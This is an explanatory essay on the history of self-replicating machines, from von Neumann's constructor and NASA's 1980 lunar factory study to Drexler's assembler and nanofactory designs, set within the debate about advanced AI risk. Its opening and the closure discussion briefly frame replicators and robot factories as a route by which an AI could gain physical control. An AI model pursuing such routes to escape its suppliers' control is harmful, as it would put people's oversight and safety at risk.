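# Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines in the argument about advanced AI risk

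## Self-replicating machines before nanotechnology, 1948 to 1980

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Mathematicians and engineers studied the idea for three decades before anyone made a detailed proposal to build such machines from single molecules. The idea entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI is a program running on computers that people own, house and supply with electricity. Anyone who argues that such a program could endanger humanity has to explain how it would get from producing designs and messages to controlling physical things. Self-replicating machines are one short answer, since one small device could multiply into an industry or an arsenal without human workers. From the 1980s, writers on the far future connected this idea to nanotechnology, which here means the proposal to build products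 molecule by molecule. They treated runaway self-replicating machines both as a danger comparable to AI and as a tool that an AI might use.

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, roughly the length of six carbon-carbon bonds. A covalent bond is a strong link between two atoms that share electrons. Covalent bonds hold diamonds and protein chains together, so a machine that builds at this scale has to make and break them. A replicator is a self-replicating machine, and its closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. Unless closure is full, someone has to supply the rest, so a replicator with 90 per cent closure depends on others for a tenth of what it needs.

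Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The standard account of how one might arise goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician Irving John Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. He called the resulting rapid growth in capability an intelligence explosion. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not see it only as a threat. This section concerns an older loop, which multiplies hardware rather than improving designs.

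### Von Neumann's scheme

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who devised the basic design that almost all computers still follow, began lecturing on self-reproducing machines in 1948. His fullest treatment of them is von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. His colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed the book after von Neumann died, working from an unfinished manuscript and a bad lecture transcript.

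Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool looks more complicated than anything it makes, apparently because a machine that makes X must contain a complete description of X and the rules for making it. By this reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. He remarked that anyone can get into a state of mind in which either conclusion seems obvious, although the two contradict each other.

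His way out was a design with four pieces. The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, written on a kind of tape, and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, takes a description and turns it into two identical ones. The controller, C, only switches the other two on and off, ties things together and cuts them loose. The fourth piece is the description itself. Write φ(X) for the description of X, and let X be the whole apparatus A + B + C. The machine then starts as (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) and runs as follows:

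1. C switches on B, which makes two copies of φ(A + B + C) out of one.
2. C switches on A, which reads one copy as instructions, consumes it, and assembles a second A + B + C.
3. C fastens the remaining copy to the new machine and releases both.

The offspring now has everything the parent had at the start, but the parent has given away its only description. Burks points out that if B makes one more copy of it, both machines end up complete.

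Von Neumann's scheme answers an old objection that no machine could reproduce itself, because its description would be part of the machine and so would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. In his scheme, φ(A + B + C) describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not φ itself. The copier makes the offspring's tape by reproducing the marks without interpreting them. The same tape is therefore used once as instructions and once as text to copy, which avoids the regress. The definition isn't circular either, because von Neumann first specified A, B and C, none of which reproduces by itself, to work for any X, and then substituted A + B + C for X.

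Von Neumann extended the scheme into a theory of manufacturing by adding a further device, D, to the description, so that the machine produces D along with a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the mid-century work, identifies this step as the origin of the "maker-replicator", a self-reproducing machine that serves as a general-purpose factory. Von Neumann also used D to model mutation. A random error in the tape's description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile, but an error in the description of D yields a machine that still copies itself and makes a slightly different product. All its descendants then make that product too.

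Biologists later found the same division of labour in the cell. Cellular machinery reads DNA, by way of RNA, as instructions for building proteins. When the cell divides, other machinery copies the DNA letter by letter without interpreting it. Von Neumann presented his design five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. In a 1944 book, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had supposed that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder. The biologist Sydney Brenner went through von Neumann's components in an interview for Web of Stories and concluded that von Neumann was right and Schrödinger wrong, because chromosomes carry a description of the builder, which an existing builder must read.

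Von Neumann also guessed that below some threshold, probably in the millions of parts, machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above it, he thought, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. This guess comes close to Good's later argument. Von Neumann showed that copying without loss is possible, but he had no measure of complication and barely addressed whether a line of machines could keep improving.

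### Free parts and raw materials

Von Neumann developed two versions and finished neither. In the earlier, kinematic model, a machine floats among an unlimited supply of spare parts, catches them one at a time, tests each to identify it, and joins the right ones together. There were eight kinds of part: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a device that welds and a device that cuts. The model is easy to picture, but it is hard to prove anything about it, and von Neumann never got beyond an informal account. He set aside fuel, force and energy.

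His friend Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that mathematics could handle, the cellular model. Space is an endless chequerboard in which every square holds the same small automaton. Each automaton can be in any of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own current state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of states. It builds by extending an arm of active squares into empty territory and switching the squares at the tip into the states specified by its tape. Von Neumann set out to design a universal constructor in this setting, square by square, and with it a self-reproducing machine. His manuscript breaks off before the tape unit is finished, and Burks supplied the rest of the design in the 1966 book. Later researchers simplified it. Pesavento (1995) recounts in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that Edgar Codd reduced the number of states but needed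 a more intricate constructor, and that Christopher Langton showed a pattern can copy itself without being able to build everything else. The model gained its rigour by leaving out physical constraints. Its patterns have no weight and move only by being erased in one place and redrawn in another, and its raw material is blank space, which is always in the right place.

Both models supply the machine with ready-made parts. Von Neumann told his audience in Illinois that by taking the elementary parts as given, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. If the parts are too large, there is no problem left to solve, but if they are single atoms, one gets caught up in physics before reaching the question of organisation.

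*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one missing fuse. A working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which then works too. In a sense the first robot has reproduced, but nearly all the order in the second was there beforehand. A virus is similar, since it brings a short set of instructions to a cell that already contains the machinery. The opposite extreme is an imaginary device that copies itself out of a hot gas of mixed elements. On this view, self-replication is a matter of degree, depending on how much order the machine has to supply and how much it finds. The physical replicators of the 1950s were near the robots' end of the scale. Lionel Penrose's were wooden blocks that hooked together in pairs when he shook their tray, provided that a hooked pair was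 already among them. Homer Jacobson's ran on a model railway.

### Moore, Feynman and Dyson

In a 1956 *Scientific American* article, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proposed self-replicating machines that would make their own parts from raw materials instead of relying on ready-made ones. These "artificial living plants" would live at the seashore, draw energy from sunlight, and build more of their kind from what they extracted from air, water and soil. People would harvest them like crops for the materials they had collected, such as magnesium from seawater. Moore did not offer a design, but later worries about escape all start from his idea of a replicator that lives outdoors and feeds on the ordinary environment.

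In his talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", given at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959, the theoretical physicist Richard Feynman argued that no law of physics known to him forbade placing atoms one by one. To build at smaller scales, he proposed remote-controlled mechanical hands that would make ten sets of hands at a quarter of their size, which would make a hundred sets at a sixteenth, and so on. He estimated that a billion lathes at one four-thousandth of normal scale would together use less than 2 per cent of the metal in one ordinary lathe, and they could all work at once. He also expected problems, such as tiny parts sticking to each other. Later writers on nanotechnology adopted the talk as their founding text, but it does not describe a self-replicating machine. Feynman's hands make only smaller hands, not copies of themselves, and a person operates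 them. In the 1980s, K. Eric Drexler combined molecule-by-molecule construction with von Neumann's constructor in one imagined device, the assembler.

In a 1972 lecture, excerpted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that engineers would learn within a century to build an "egg machine". With the right program, the egg and its progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to do economic tasks of any size, such as building cities, planting gardens, launching spacecraft or raising chickens. In *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he imagined replicators in several settings. One lands on Saturn's icy moon Enceladus and builds a fleet of small solar sailing ships, which carry ice to Mars until it rains there. Another uses desert rock to build a spreading field of solar power plants. A third is a kit for developing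 countries that want an industry quickly.

Dyson's 1972 lecture also contains one of the earliest warnings by a scientist about self-replicating machines. Used unwisely, he said, the technology "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". He feared that people would start something whose growth outran their judgement. He was not worried about the machines revolting, since in the same passage he assumed that their programs would always remain under human control. Freitas and Merkle trace fears of machines getting out of hand back through fiction and essays to the 1910s, but Dyson gave his warning alongside a serious forecast of the machines' uses.

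### NASA's lunar factory

The first detailed engineering study of self-replicating machines took place in the summer of 1980. According to Freitas (1981), *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*, eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers met in Santa Clara, California, to consider what automation could do for space missions. One team designed a lunar factory that would build copies of itself. Robert Freitas took part, edited the proceedings with William Gilbreath of NASA, and later catalogued replicator designs of every size.

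The most fully quantified design grows from a 100-ton "seed". In the first year, robots unload the seed, melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and set out a disc of machinery 120 metres across. Other robots strip-mine the soil around the edge. A chemical section uses acid to separate the soil into elements, a fabrication section casts and laser-cuts parts from basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium, and an assembly section puts the parts together. A roof of solar cells covers everything, and a computer at the hub directs the work. The estimated masses of the subsystems added up to between 63 and 146 tons, and their power demand to between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The team estimated that the full replication program would take at most about a trillion bits, which by its own rough figures was a hundred times the information in the human genome and a hundredth of what a human brain stores.

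The team chose 100 tons and one year per copy as trial values before estimating the subsystems. It chose 100 tons partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much, partly because some equipment works poorly when made smaller, and partly because the figure fell between earlier estimates. The subsystem estimates then gave a range that included 100 tons. The team concluded that it had shown feasibility "at least tentatively", but called its numbers crude.

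Given a replication time, the rest is arithmetic. If every replicator makes one copy of itself in time T, and every copy does the same, the number after time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

If T is one year, a single finished 100-ton factory becomes 2^10 = 1,024 factories after ten years, weighing about 102,000 tons and covering some 12 square kilometres. After twenty years there are just over a million, and after thirty there are 1.07 billion. The team estimated that about three billion seeds would cover the whole surface of the Moon, so the factories would occupy roughly a third of it after thirty years and all of it eighteen months later.

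Each factory gets its power from sunlight on its own roof, so energy runs out when space does. A disc 120 metres across, with cells of the 15 per cent efficiency that the team assumed for another design, yields about 2.3 megawatts when the sun is overhead. This is little more than the nominal demand of 1.7 megawatts, and the top of the estimated range would require five such roofs.

Growth can also slow long before the ground is full. If factories stand packed side by side, those in the middle have no room to build, and only the rim keeps expanding. The total then grows with the square of time instead of doubling at a steady rate. The team answered that internal transport could keep the inner regions supplied and working. That helps, but the soil still has to come in across the edge, and when a disc's area grows a hundredfold, its edge grows only tenfold. The design also allowed for sending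 new seeds to distant sites, which avoids this limit until those sites run out.

Freitas and Gilbreath tabulate two rates of growth. In the first, each factory works only on its own copy. In the second, which they call "fast exponential", all existing factories work together on the next one, so N factories finish it in 1/N of a year.

| Working years | Calendar years | Tons per year, simple doubling | Tons per year, "fast exponential" |
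|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1,236,700 |
| 15 | 30 | 1,638,400 | 183,542,600 |
| 20 | 40 | 52,428,800 | 27,240,137,200 |

The most repeated claim, a million tons a year after ten years, comes from the table's last column. Those are working years, each of which the table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered plant stands idle through the two-week lunar night. Simple doubling gives a twentieth as much. Taken literally, the faster schedule is hard to believe, because 100,000 factories spread over more than a thousand square kilometres would have to finish a 100-ton plant every five minutes. A more charitable reading is that each factory enlarges itself continuously and puts every new machine to work at once, like interest that compounds daily instead of yearly, so the total grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2. Either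 way, modest changes in the assumptions, which were the weakest part of the study, change the result after a decade or two by factors of ten or a thousand.

### How much of itself could the factory make?

The team saw closure as the fundamental problem. It asked whether the system could process every material and make every part it contains (matter closure), power itself (energy closure), and direct its own work without help from Earth (information closure).

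The team measured material needs by the amount of soil required per kilogram of machine. If an element makes up a share O of the finished machines and a share I of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction E of what is there, each kilogram of machine requires O/(E × I) kilograms of soil. For example, an element that forms 1 per cent of the machines but 0.1 per cent of the soil, recovered at 50 per cent, requires twenty kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If the plant extracts all its elements from the same stream, the element that requires the most soil determines how much the plant must process, so a designer does well to avoid rare elements.

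Parts are harder, because the machines that make parts consist of parts. Each gap in the list requires a new machine, whose own parts may create new gaps. The list ends only if each part needs, on average, fewer than one new kind of part to produce it: at 0.5 the full list is twice as long as the first draft, and at 0.9 it is ten times as long. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, a companion NASA report, argued that the list must be finite. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, a smaller number of operations can make those parts, and a still smaller number of machines can carry out those operations. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and human industry as a whole is an example, since its machines make all its machines. But that industry covers a planet and employs a large part of humanity. The team conceded that nobody knew the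 minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and the feasibility of a 100-ton seed depends on that size.

The team therefore proposed to work up to closure in four phases on Earth. In the first, a robot arm would assemble a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, and the duplicate would have to do the same, as a "fertility test". In the second, the robot would also make other products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in the fourth, only ores and soil. The team expected each of the last two phases to be much harder than anything before it. NASA did not take up the programme.

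The closure figure of 90 to 96 per cent that people quote from the study comes from earlier papers on space factories that made useful goods but did not copy themselves, so it is at best an indication of what a replicator could reach. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent were called "vitamin parts", because a body needs vitamins in small amounts and cannot make them. The study's examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, all light and hard to manufacture, so shipping them from Earth looked sensible.

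Importing "vitamin parts", the parts a factory cannot make for itself, is sensible for one factory. But a thousand factories of 100 tons each would need 4,000 to 10,000 tons of them, forty to a hundred times the mass of the original seed, and the requirement doubles whenever the number of factories does. A replicator without full closure, meaning one that cannot make all its own parts, can therefore multiply only as fast as its suppliers deliver, and they can stop it by not delivering. Fears of runaway machines assume that replicators can be made to produce the last few per cent themselves. The same gap appears in recent arguments about AI-controlled robot factories, where the scarcest part may well be the computer chips that the AI runs on.

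## Drexler's design for molecular manufacturing, 1981 to 1992

Von Neumann wanted to keep physics out of his theory of self-reproducing machines, so their parts were not single atoms. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up that physics in a four-page paper, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981). He argued that people could learn to build devices with every atom in a specified place, and could begin with tools already found in living cells.

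### Proteins as the first tools

Feynman had proposed to work downwards, using mechanical hands to make smaller ones. Drexler saw a limit to this, because chipmakers handle atoms in bulk, and as devices shrink, the graininess of matter causes irregularities. Cells build upwards from molecules. Their main products are proteins, chains of small molecules called amino acids that fold into definite shapes. Drexler listed the mechanical parts that cells already have. Microtubules act as struts and collagen as cable. Bacteria swim by turning a filament, the flagellum, with a reversible rotary motor. The pockets in which enzymes grip other molecules work as clamps, and the genetic system stores and reads a program, much as the controller of a machine tool does. He reasoned that engineers could combine such parts into an arm that wields molecular tools.

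By 1981 biologists could write a gene and have bacteria produce the protein it specified. Nobody would have to fit the parts together by hand, because molecules with matching surfaces stick to each other in solution. The ribosome, the cell's protein-building machine, contains more than fifty different proteins and assembles itself even in a test tube. But chemists could not predict the shape of a natural protein from its sequence of amino acids, so it seemed that nobody could design a sequence that would fold into a desired shape.

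Drexler answered that designing a protein is easier than predicting how a natural one folds. Someone who studies natural proteins has to work with the ones evolution produced. Evolution can preserve a protein that folds even if its fold is hard to predict, and random mutations weaken the fold until it is only just stable enough. An engineer can choose sequences that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, each one of twenty kinds, has about 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 of them folded predictably, there would still be about 10^600 usable designs. These numbers were illustrative and don't show that anyone could find the usable designs, but design and prediction do differ in this way.

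Evidence soon supported Drexler on this point. In a follow-up note of 1988, he reported that Lynne Regan and William DeGrado had designed a small protein called alpha-4 from first principles, while predicting how natural proteins fold remained an unsolved problem. Alpha-4's folded form was more stable than its unfolded form by about 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of its size. Its designers had favoured stability in every choice, whereas natural proteins were under no evolutionary pressure to be as stable as possible.

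Protein machines would need water and mild temperatures, so Drexler wanted them mainly as tools for building a second generation of machines. These would be compact structures with strong bonds in all three dimensions. They could work in a near-vacuum or at extreme temperatures, and so could use molecules too reactive to survive in water. Drexler rejected the objection that organisms would already contain such machines if they were useful. He replied that the same reasoning would imply that wheels are useless and that nerves carry signals faster than wires. Evolution can produce only designs that are reachable through small steps, so organisms may lack a machine even if it would be useful.

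Drexler claimed that a sceptic would have to deny one of three things: that anyone could design proteins, that proteins could form complex machines, or that protein machines could build a second generation of machines. He had better support for the first two than for the third. Bacteria were already making artificial proteins to order, and every cell contains moving protein machinery. For the step from wet proteins to dry, densely bonded machines, he could cite only the breadth of organic chemistry and the advantage of choosing where a reaction happens, and he gave no sequence of reactions that would produce such machines.

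### The assembler

The 1981 paper mentions replication only in passing, where it says that automated plants could make more production equipment at almost no labour cost. Drexler made replication central to his popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, which also warned of the dangers. The book's main device is the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that can build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules, and to a ribosome with more freedom. A ribosome follows instructions on a strand of RNA and adds amino acids one at a time to a chain, always with the same kind of bond. An assembler would also follow instructions, but it would add each fragment at a chosen place and angle. It could change tools to form several kinds of bond, and could push on the molecules to supply energy that a reaction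 needs.

The assembler builds from atoms and small molecules, which eases the closure problem that left the lunar factory dependent on imported ball bearings and microelectronics. At the molecular scale, a bearing and a computer are both arrangements of a few common elements, and one arm might build either. Atoms are also free of defects because they don't have to be manufactured. But the arm reaches full closure only if its tools can make everything it contains, including the tools themselves.

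An assembler does not have to carry its own instructions. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture", in which an outside computer sends each command as an acoustic, electrical or chemical signal, which can also deliver power. Such a device lacks information closure, meaning that it does not contain all the instructions it needs to copy itself, so it stops working when the signal stops.

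A section heading in *Engines of Creation* refers to "universal assemblers", a phrase that caused lasting confusion. It suggests machines that can build anything, and it invites comparison with the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Drexler discussed the phrase in an interview with Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. The interviewers included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said that he had never claimed universality in the Turing machine's sense, and that critics such as the chemist Richard Smalley had attacked a claim he did not make.

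The book supports him, since it states that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Freitas and Merkle add that the phrase occurs only in the heading, and nowhere in Drexler's technical book. Assemblers might be unable to build a structure that is stable when complete because it would fall apart at every half-built stage, or because it needs a reaction for which no tool exists. In the interview, Drexler described a factory that makes a range of products using many specialised mechanisms, each suited to particular input molecules, but only products that its programming language can specify. Still, he wrote the heading himself, and a reader could reasonably have taken it literally.

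### Chemistry by machine

The interview also contrasts the standard of proof in *Engines of Creation* with that in Drexler's technical work. The book explored what people might eventually make with machines built by other machines, several generations on from those of 1986. In his technical work, Drexler considered a narrower range of materials and products and tried to argue more conservatively. He set out the analysis in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He published a fuller version as a book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

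The central process in *Nanosystems* is mechanosynthesis, chemical synthesis in which a machine holds the reacting molecules and brings them together at a chosen spot. In an ordinary flask, molecules collide at random and react when two meet at a suitable angle with enough energy. A chemist who wants to change only one of twenty similar bonds in a large molecule therefore needs a clever strategy, whereas a machine can select the bond by its position. To add a carbon atom to a diamond surface, for example, a tool that strongly attracts hydrogen would pull a single hydrogen atom off the surface, leaving a carbon atom ready to bond. A second tool would press a fragment containing carbon against that spot until a bond formed, then pull away and leave the fragment behind. Other machinery would have to recharge both tools before they could be used again.

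Tools this reactive would bond with water, air or each other, so the work has to happen in a sealed space free of stray molecules. An arm that touches the wrong place may also bond to it permanently.

The products would mostly be diamondoid, which means stiff, densely bonded, carbon-rich material resembling diamond. Drexler preferred it not only for its strength but also because a diamondoid part can hardly take any shape other than the one designed, whereas a protein chain has to fold into its shape. In the 2015 interview he said that "soft" machines, which assemble themselves in solution, are hard to design but fairly simple to make, while "hard" machines are simple to design but nobody can yet make them. The book's long chapters on bearings, gears, pumps and motors cover hard machines, whose behavior is easiest to calculate but impossible to test by experiment.

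Some design rules for machine parts change at the nanometre scale. For example, oil can't lubricate a bearing a few nanometres across. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares a lubricant molecule at that scale to a piece of grit. The bearings in *Nanosystems* instead rely on smooth, mismatched surfaces whose atoms never all lock together at once.

### Holding a molecule still

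Heat keeps every molecular arm in motion, so Drexler had to show that the motion would not spoil the placement. The calculation treats the tip of the arm as a mass on a spring. The spring's stiffness, ks, is the force that pulls the tip back for each metre of displacement. At temperature T, such a spring stores on average ½kT of energy along each direction, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The energy in a spring displaced by σ is ½ks·σ². Setting the two equal gives

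σ = √(kT/ks)

where σ is the typical distance of the tip from its intended position. Freitas later used the same classical formula in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is within the range of scanning probe microscopes, instruments that feel a surface with a fine tip. Dividing one by the other gives 4.1 × 10^-22 square metres, and the square root is 2.0 × 10^-11 metres, or 0.02 nanometres. A carbon-carbon bond is about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tip typically strays by an eighth or so of a bond length.

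This answers the objection that heat must blur any nanoscale tool beyond atomic precision. It does not by itself show that a factory would be reliable, because that depends on how often rare large errors occur. The displacements follow a bell curve. With these figures, the tip is off by at least half a bond length along one axis about twice in ten thousand tries, and by at least a whole bond length about once in seven trillion. The acceptable displacement depends on how close the nearest wrong reaction site is. If the limit is half a bond length, an error rate of two in ten thousand is far too high for building a machine with millions of atoms. Doubling the stiffness to 20 newtons per metre would cut that rate about a thousandfold.

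Drexler's arm is short and thick to make it stiff. It is 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick, and contains about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. The bending stiffness of a rod fixed at one end rises with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length, so an arm of the same length but half the thickness would bend sixteen times as far under the same force. A solid diamond rod of the arm's dimensions would have a stiffness of roughly 100 newtons per metre. Joints and a hollow core would make a real arm less stiff, but the margin over the stiffness it needs is large.

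The formula also shows why protein would be too flexible for the final machines. Diamond is at least a hundred times as stiff as typical protein. A protein copy of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would have a stiffness of 0.1 or less, and its tip would stray by 0.2 nanometres or more, which is longer than a bond. In 1981 Drexler had written that ordinary thermal vibration would still allow protein-built tools to reach atomic precision. By 2015 he was more cautious, and proposed a first-generation molecular "3D printer" that would work in solution and position its head to within about a nanometre. He said it would not be stiff enough to place small molecules. It would only unblock chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach by themselves.

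The calculation covers only the arm, but Freitas and Merkle stress that the stiffness of the whole loop from the tool tip to the workpiece matters. Springs joined end to end are softer together than the softest one alone. An arm with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and a tool with a stiffness of 10 have a combined stiffness of about 9. More seriously, the formula leaves out chemistry. Even when the tip is in exactly the right place, the atoms beneath it may rearrange into something else, or the fragment may stay bonded to the tool. *Nanosystems* estimates such reactions one by one with the computational methods of its time, and those estimates are less certain than the mechanics.

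### From one arm to a factory

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need over a billion years to build one gram. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so building one in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion such arms. Freitas and Merkle allow about 10 million atoms for an arm with its supports, so all the arms together would weigh only two or three grams.

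*Engines of Creation* relied on replication to produce so many machines. Starting from one assembler, 54 doublings are enough to make 14 quadrillion. This takes 15 hours if each doubling takes 1,000 seconds, and about two months if each takes a little over a day, which is still short by industrial standards.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler moved towards a nanofactory, a fixed, enclosed factory of molecular machines that makes products without free-moving replicators. Molecules enter in solution, and sorting devices with pockets shaped for one kind of molecule pick them out and line them up. The molecules then pass through mills, in which belts and rollers bring the same two reactive groups together over and over. Each mill makes only one kind of block, but it is fast. In Drexler's 2015 figures, parts spaced a nanometre apart move at 10 centimetres a second, which gives 100 million reactions a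 second. Programmable arms join standard blocks, up to a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) in size, into a variety of larger products.

The joining happens in stages, a scheme called convergent assembly. Small machines pass their products to larger machines, which join them and pass the results to still larger ones. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's illustration that if every piece consisted of a thousand smaller pieces, ten levels of assembly would separate a car from its molecules. Larger machines take longer over each movement. At 10 centimetres a second, a tip crosses 100 nanometres in a millionth of a second but takes a second to cross 10 centimetres. The larger machines also handle far more matter per movement, so a few slow machines at the top can keep up with a vast number of fast ones at the bottom.

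The factory needs computers to direct it, and *Nanosystems* describes ones that use sliding rods instead of electric currents. A knob on one rod blocks a crossing rod or lets it pass, depending on the first rod's position. Rods arranged this way can form logic gates, and enough gates can form a complete processor. Oscillating drive rods serve as the clock.

The example system in the book weighs about a kilogram and produces a kilogram of goods, up to about 20 centimetres across, in roughly an hour. Freitas and Merkle note that it could copy itself in the same time if it can make all its own components. This is the closure condition again, though here no single device inside the factory can reproduce. Drexler came to regard this arrangement as simpler as well as safer. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) wrote that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines",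 because they would be more complex and less efficient than a factory.

### Copying time, errors and energy

A machine that contains N atoms and places r atoms a second needs at least N/r seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. This time depends heavily on what counts as the machine.

| Machine | Atoms | Atoms placed per second | Time to place its own number of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | 4 million | 1 million | 4 seconds |
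| Arm with supports | 10 million | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| Replicator with computer and instructions (1986) | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 seconds |
| Minimal assembler in *Nanosystems* | 20 million | 200 | 28 hours |

The often repeated figure of 1,000 seconds, about seventeen minutes, comes from the 1986 replicator in the third row. All four times assume that each operation adds one atom, that the next molecule is always at hand, and that the machine never stops to discard a faulty part. The fourth time comes from Freitas and Merkle, who describe a deliberately crude device with about a hundred moving parts. The speed depends heavily on the rate of placement. At 200 operations a second, the billion-atom replicator would take two months instead of 1,000 seconds. Drexler derived his 1986 rate of a million operations a second from the size of the arm and a modest speed of movement. Nobody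 had measured such a rate for any machine of this kind.

Errors, as well as time, limit copying. If the minimal assembler makes one mistake in 100 million operations, each copy contains 0.2 mistakes on average, and about four in five copies are perfect. At the same rate, a replicator of a billion atoms would average ten mistakes per copy. Drexler's calculations for mature arms give one error in 10^15 operations, and a popular account of 1991 gives one in 10^12. In that account, large products would also have "just a few atoms out of place", which doesn't follow from its error rate. A gram of carbon built at one error in 10^12 would contain some 50 billion misplaced atoms. A robust design could tolerate this tiny fraction, so large products wouldn't have to be perfect, but they would need spare parts and inspection.

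The 1981 paper had already proposed inspecting for errors. If a machine makes one mistake in a million steps and a checker misses one mistake in 100,000, then one step in 10^11 ends in an undetected mistake. Some cells copy their DNA with about the same error rate, which they also achieve by checking and correcting.

Freitas and Merkle estimate that molecular manufacturing needs between about 10^5 and 10^8 joules per kilogram. The figure for the bacterium *E. coli* is 4.8 × 10^7. For the high end, they assume that the machine loses as heat one bond's worth of energy, 5.56 × 10^-19 joules, for every carbon-carbon bond it makes. Each atom in diamond has four bonds and shares each with a neighbour, so there are two bonds per atom. A kilogram contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so this comes to 5.6 × 10^7 joules, or 15 kilowatt-hours.

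The low end assumes that mills recover nearly all of that energy. Molecules pull towards each other as they bond, and a stiff mechanism could let them come together slowly and use the pull to help drive the next reaction. Whether a desktop factory is practical depends on which estimate is right. A one-kilogram factory that made a kilogram of product an hour and lost all the bond energy would give off more than 15 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten electric heaters. With almost complete recovery, it would give off less than 30 watts. In 2015 Drexler suggested that a system working from raw materials might use five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, on the same scale as producing metals from ore.

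### Arguing from physical law

Drexler could not test any of these machines. He called his method "theoretical applied science" and described it in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. He asked what devices physical law permits, whether or not anyone can build them yet, while an ordinary engineer wants the best device that a factory can build now. He looked for one design that would work with a comfortable margin. If the design is sound, its performance is a lower bound on what the technology could eventually achieve. For example, he chose a rod computer, although an electronic computer of the same size would probably be faster, because the motion of a rod is easier to calculate and a slow computer was enough for the argument. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, a 1991 text for general readers, presents its sketches as descriptions of capabilities, not predictions of how people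 will do things.

The method needs no new physics, and its conclusion can hold even if a design is clumsy. As Drexler argues in Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, a combination of unproblematic components can have surprising capabilities. Most engineering innovation comes from such combinations. A generous margin also protects against errors in quantities such as strength and stiffness. If an arm turns out half as stiff as expected, the designer can thicken it.

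Margins help less with chemistry. Making the arm twice as thick won't change whether a reaction at a given site produces the intended structure. A factory needs many different reactions, and all of them have to work, as do the tools that carry them out and the steps that recharge those tools. Drexler's usual reply was to offer several routes to the same structure, so that the design didn't depend on any one of them. Minsky praised this habit in his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, where he compared long chains of reasoning about the future to a tall, slender tower. But alternatives only help if they can fail independently, and an error in calculating how bare carbon surfaces behave may affect every route that relies on such surfaces.

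*Nanosystems* does discuss how to reach molecular manufacturing, working backwards from the finished factory. Drexler identifies a simpler machine that could build the factory, then one that could build that machine, until he reaches something existing laboratories could make. The steps go from large factories to small diamondoid systems in a sealed space, then to softer machines that work in a liquid, and finally to designed molecules that assemble themselves or blocks that a microscope tip puts in place. In the 2015 interview he proposed working in liquid for as long as possible. A dry factory needs machinery to move molecules to their destination and orient them, while in a liquid the solvent carries them there and turns them in every direction.

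Each step in this argument describes a type of machine but not how to synthesise it. The argument can therefore be right about what physics allows without showing how long development would take. In 2015 Drexler said he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might possibly build one in that time.

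## Drexler's warning about replicators and thinking machines, 1986

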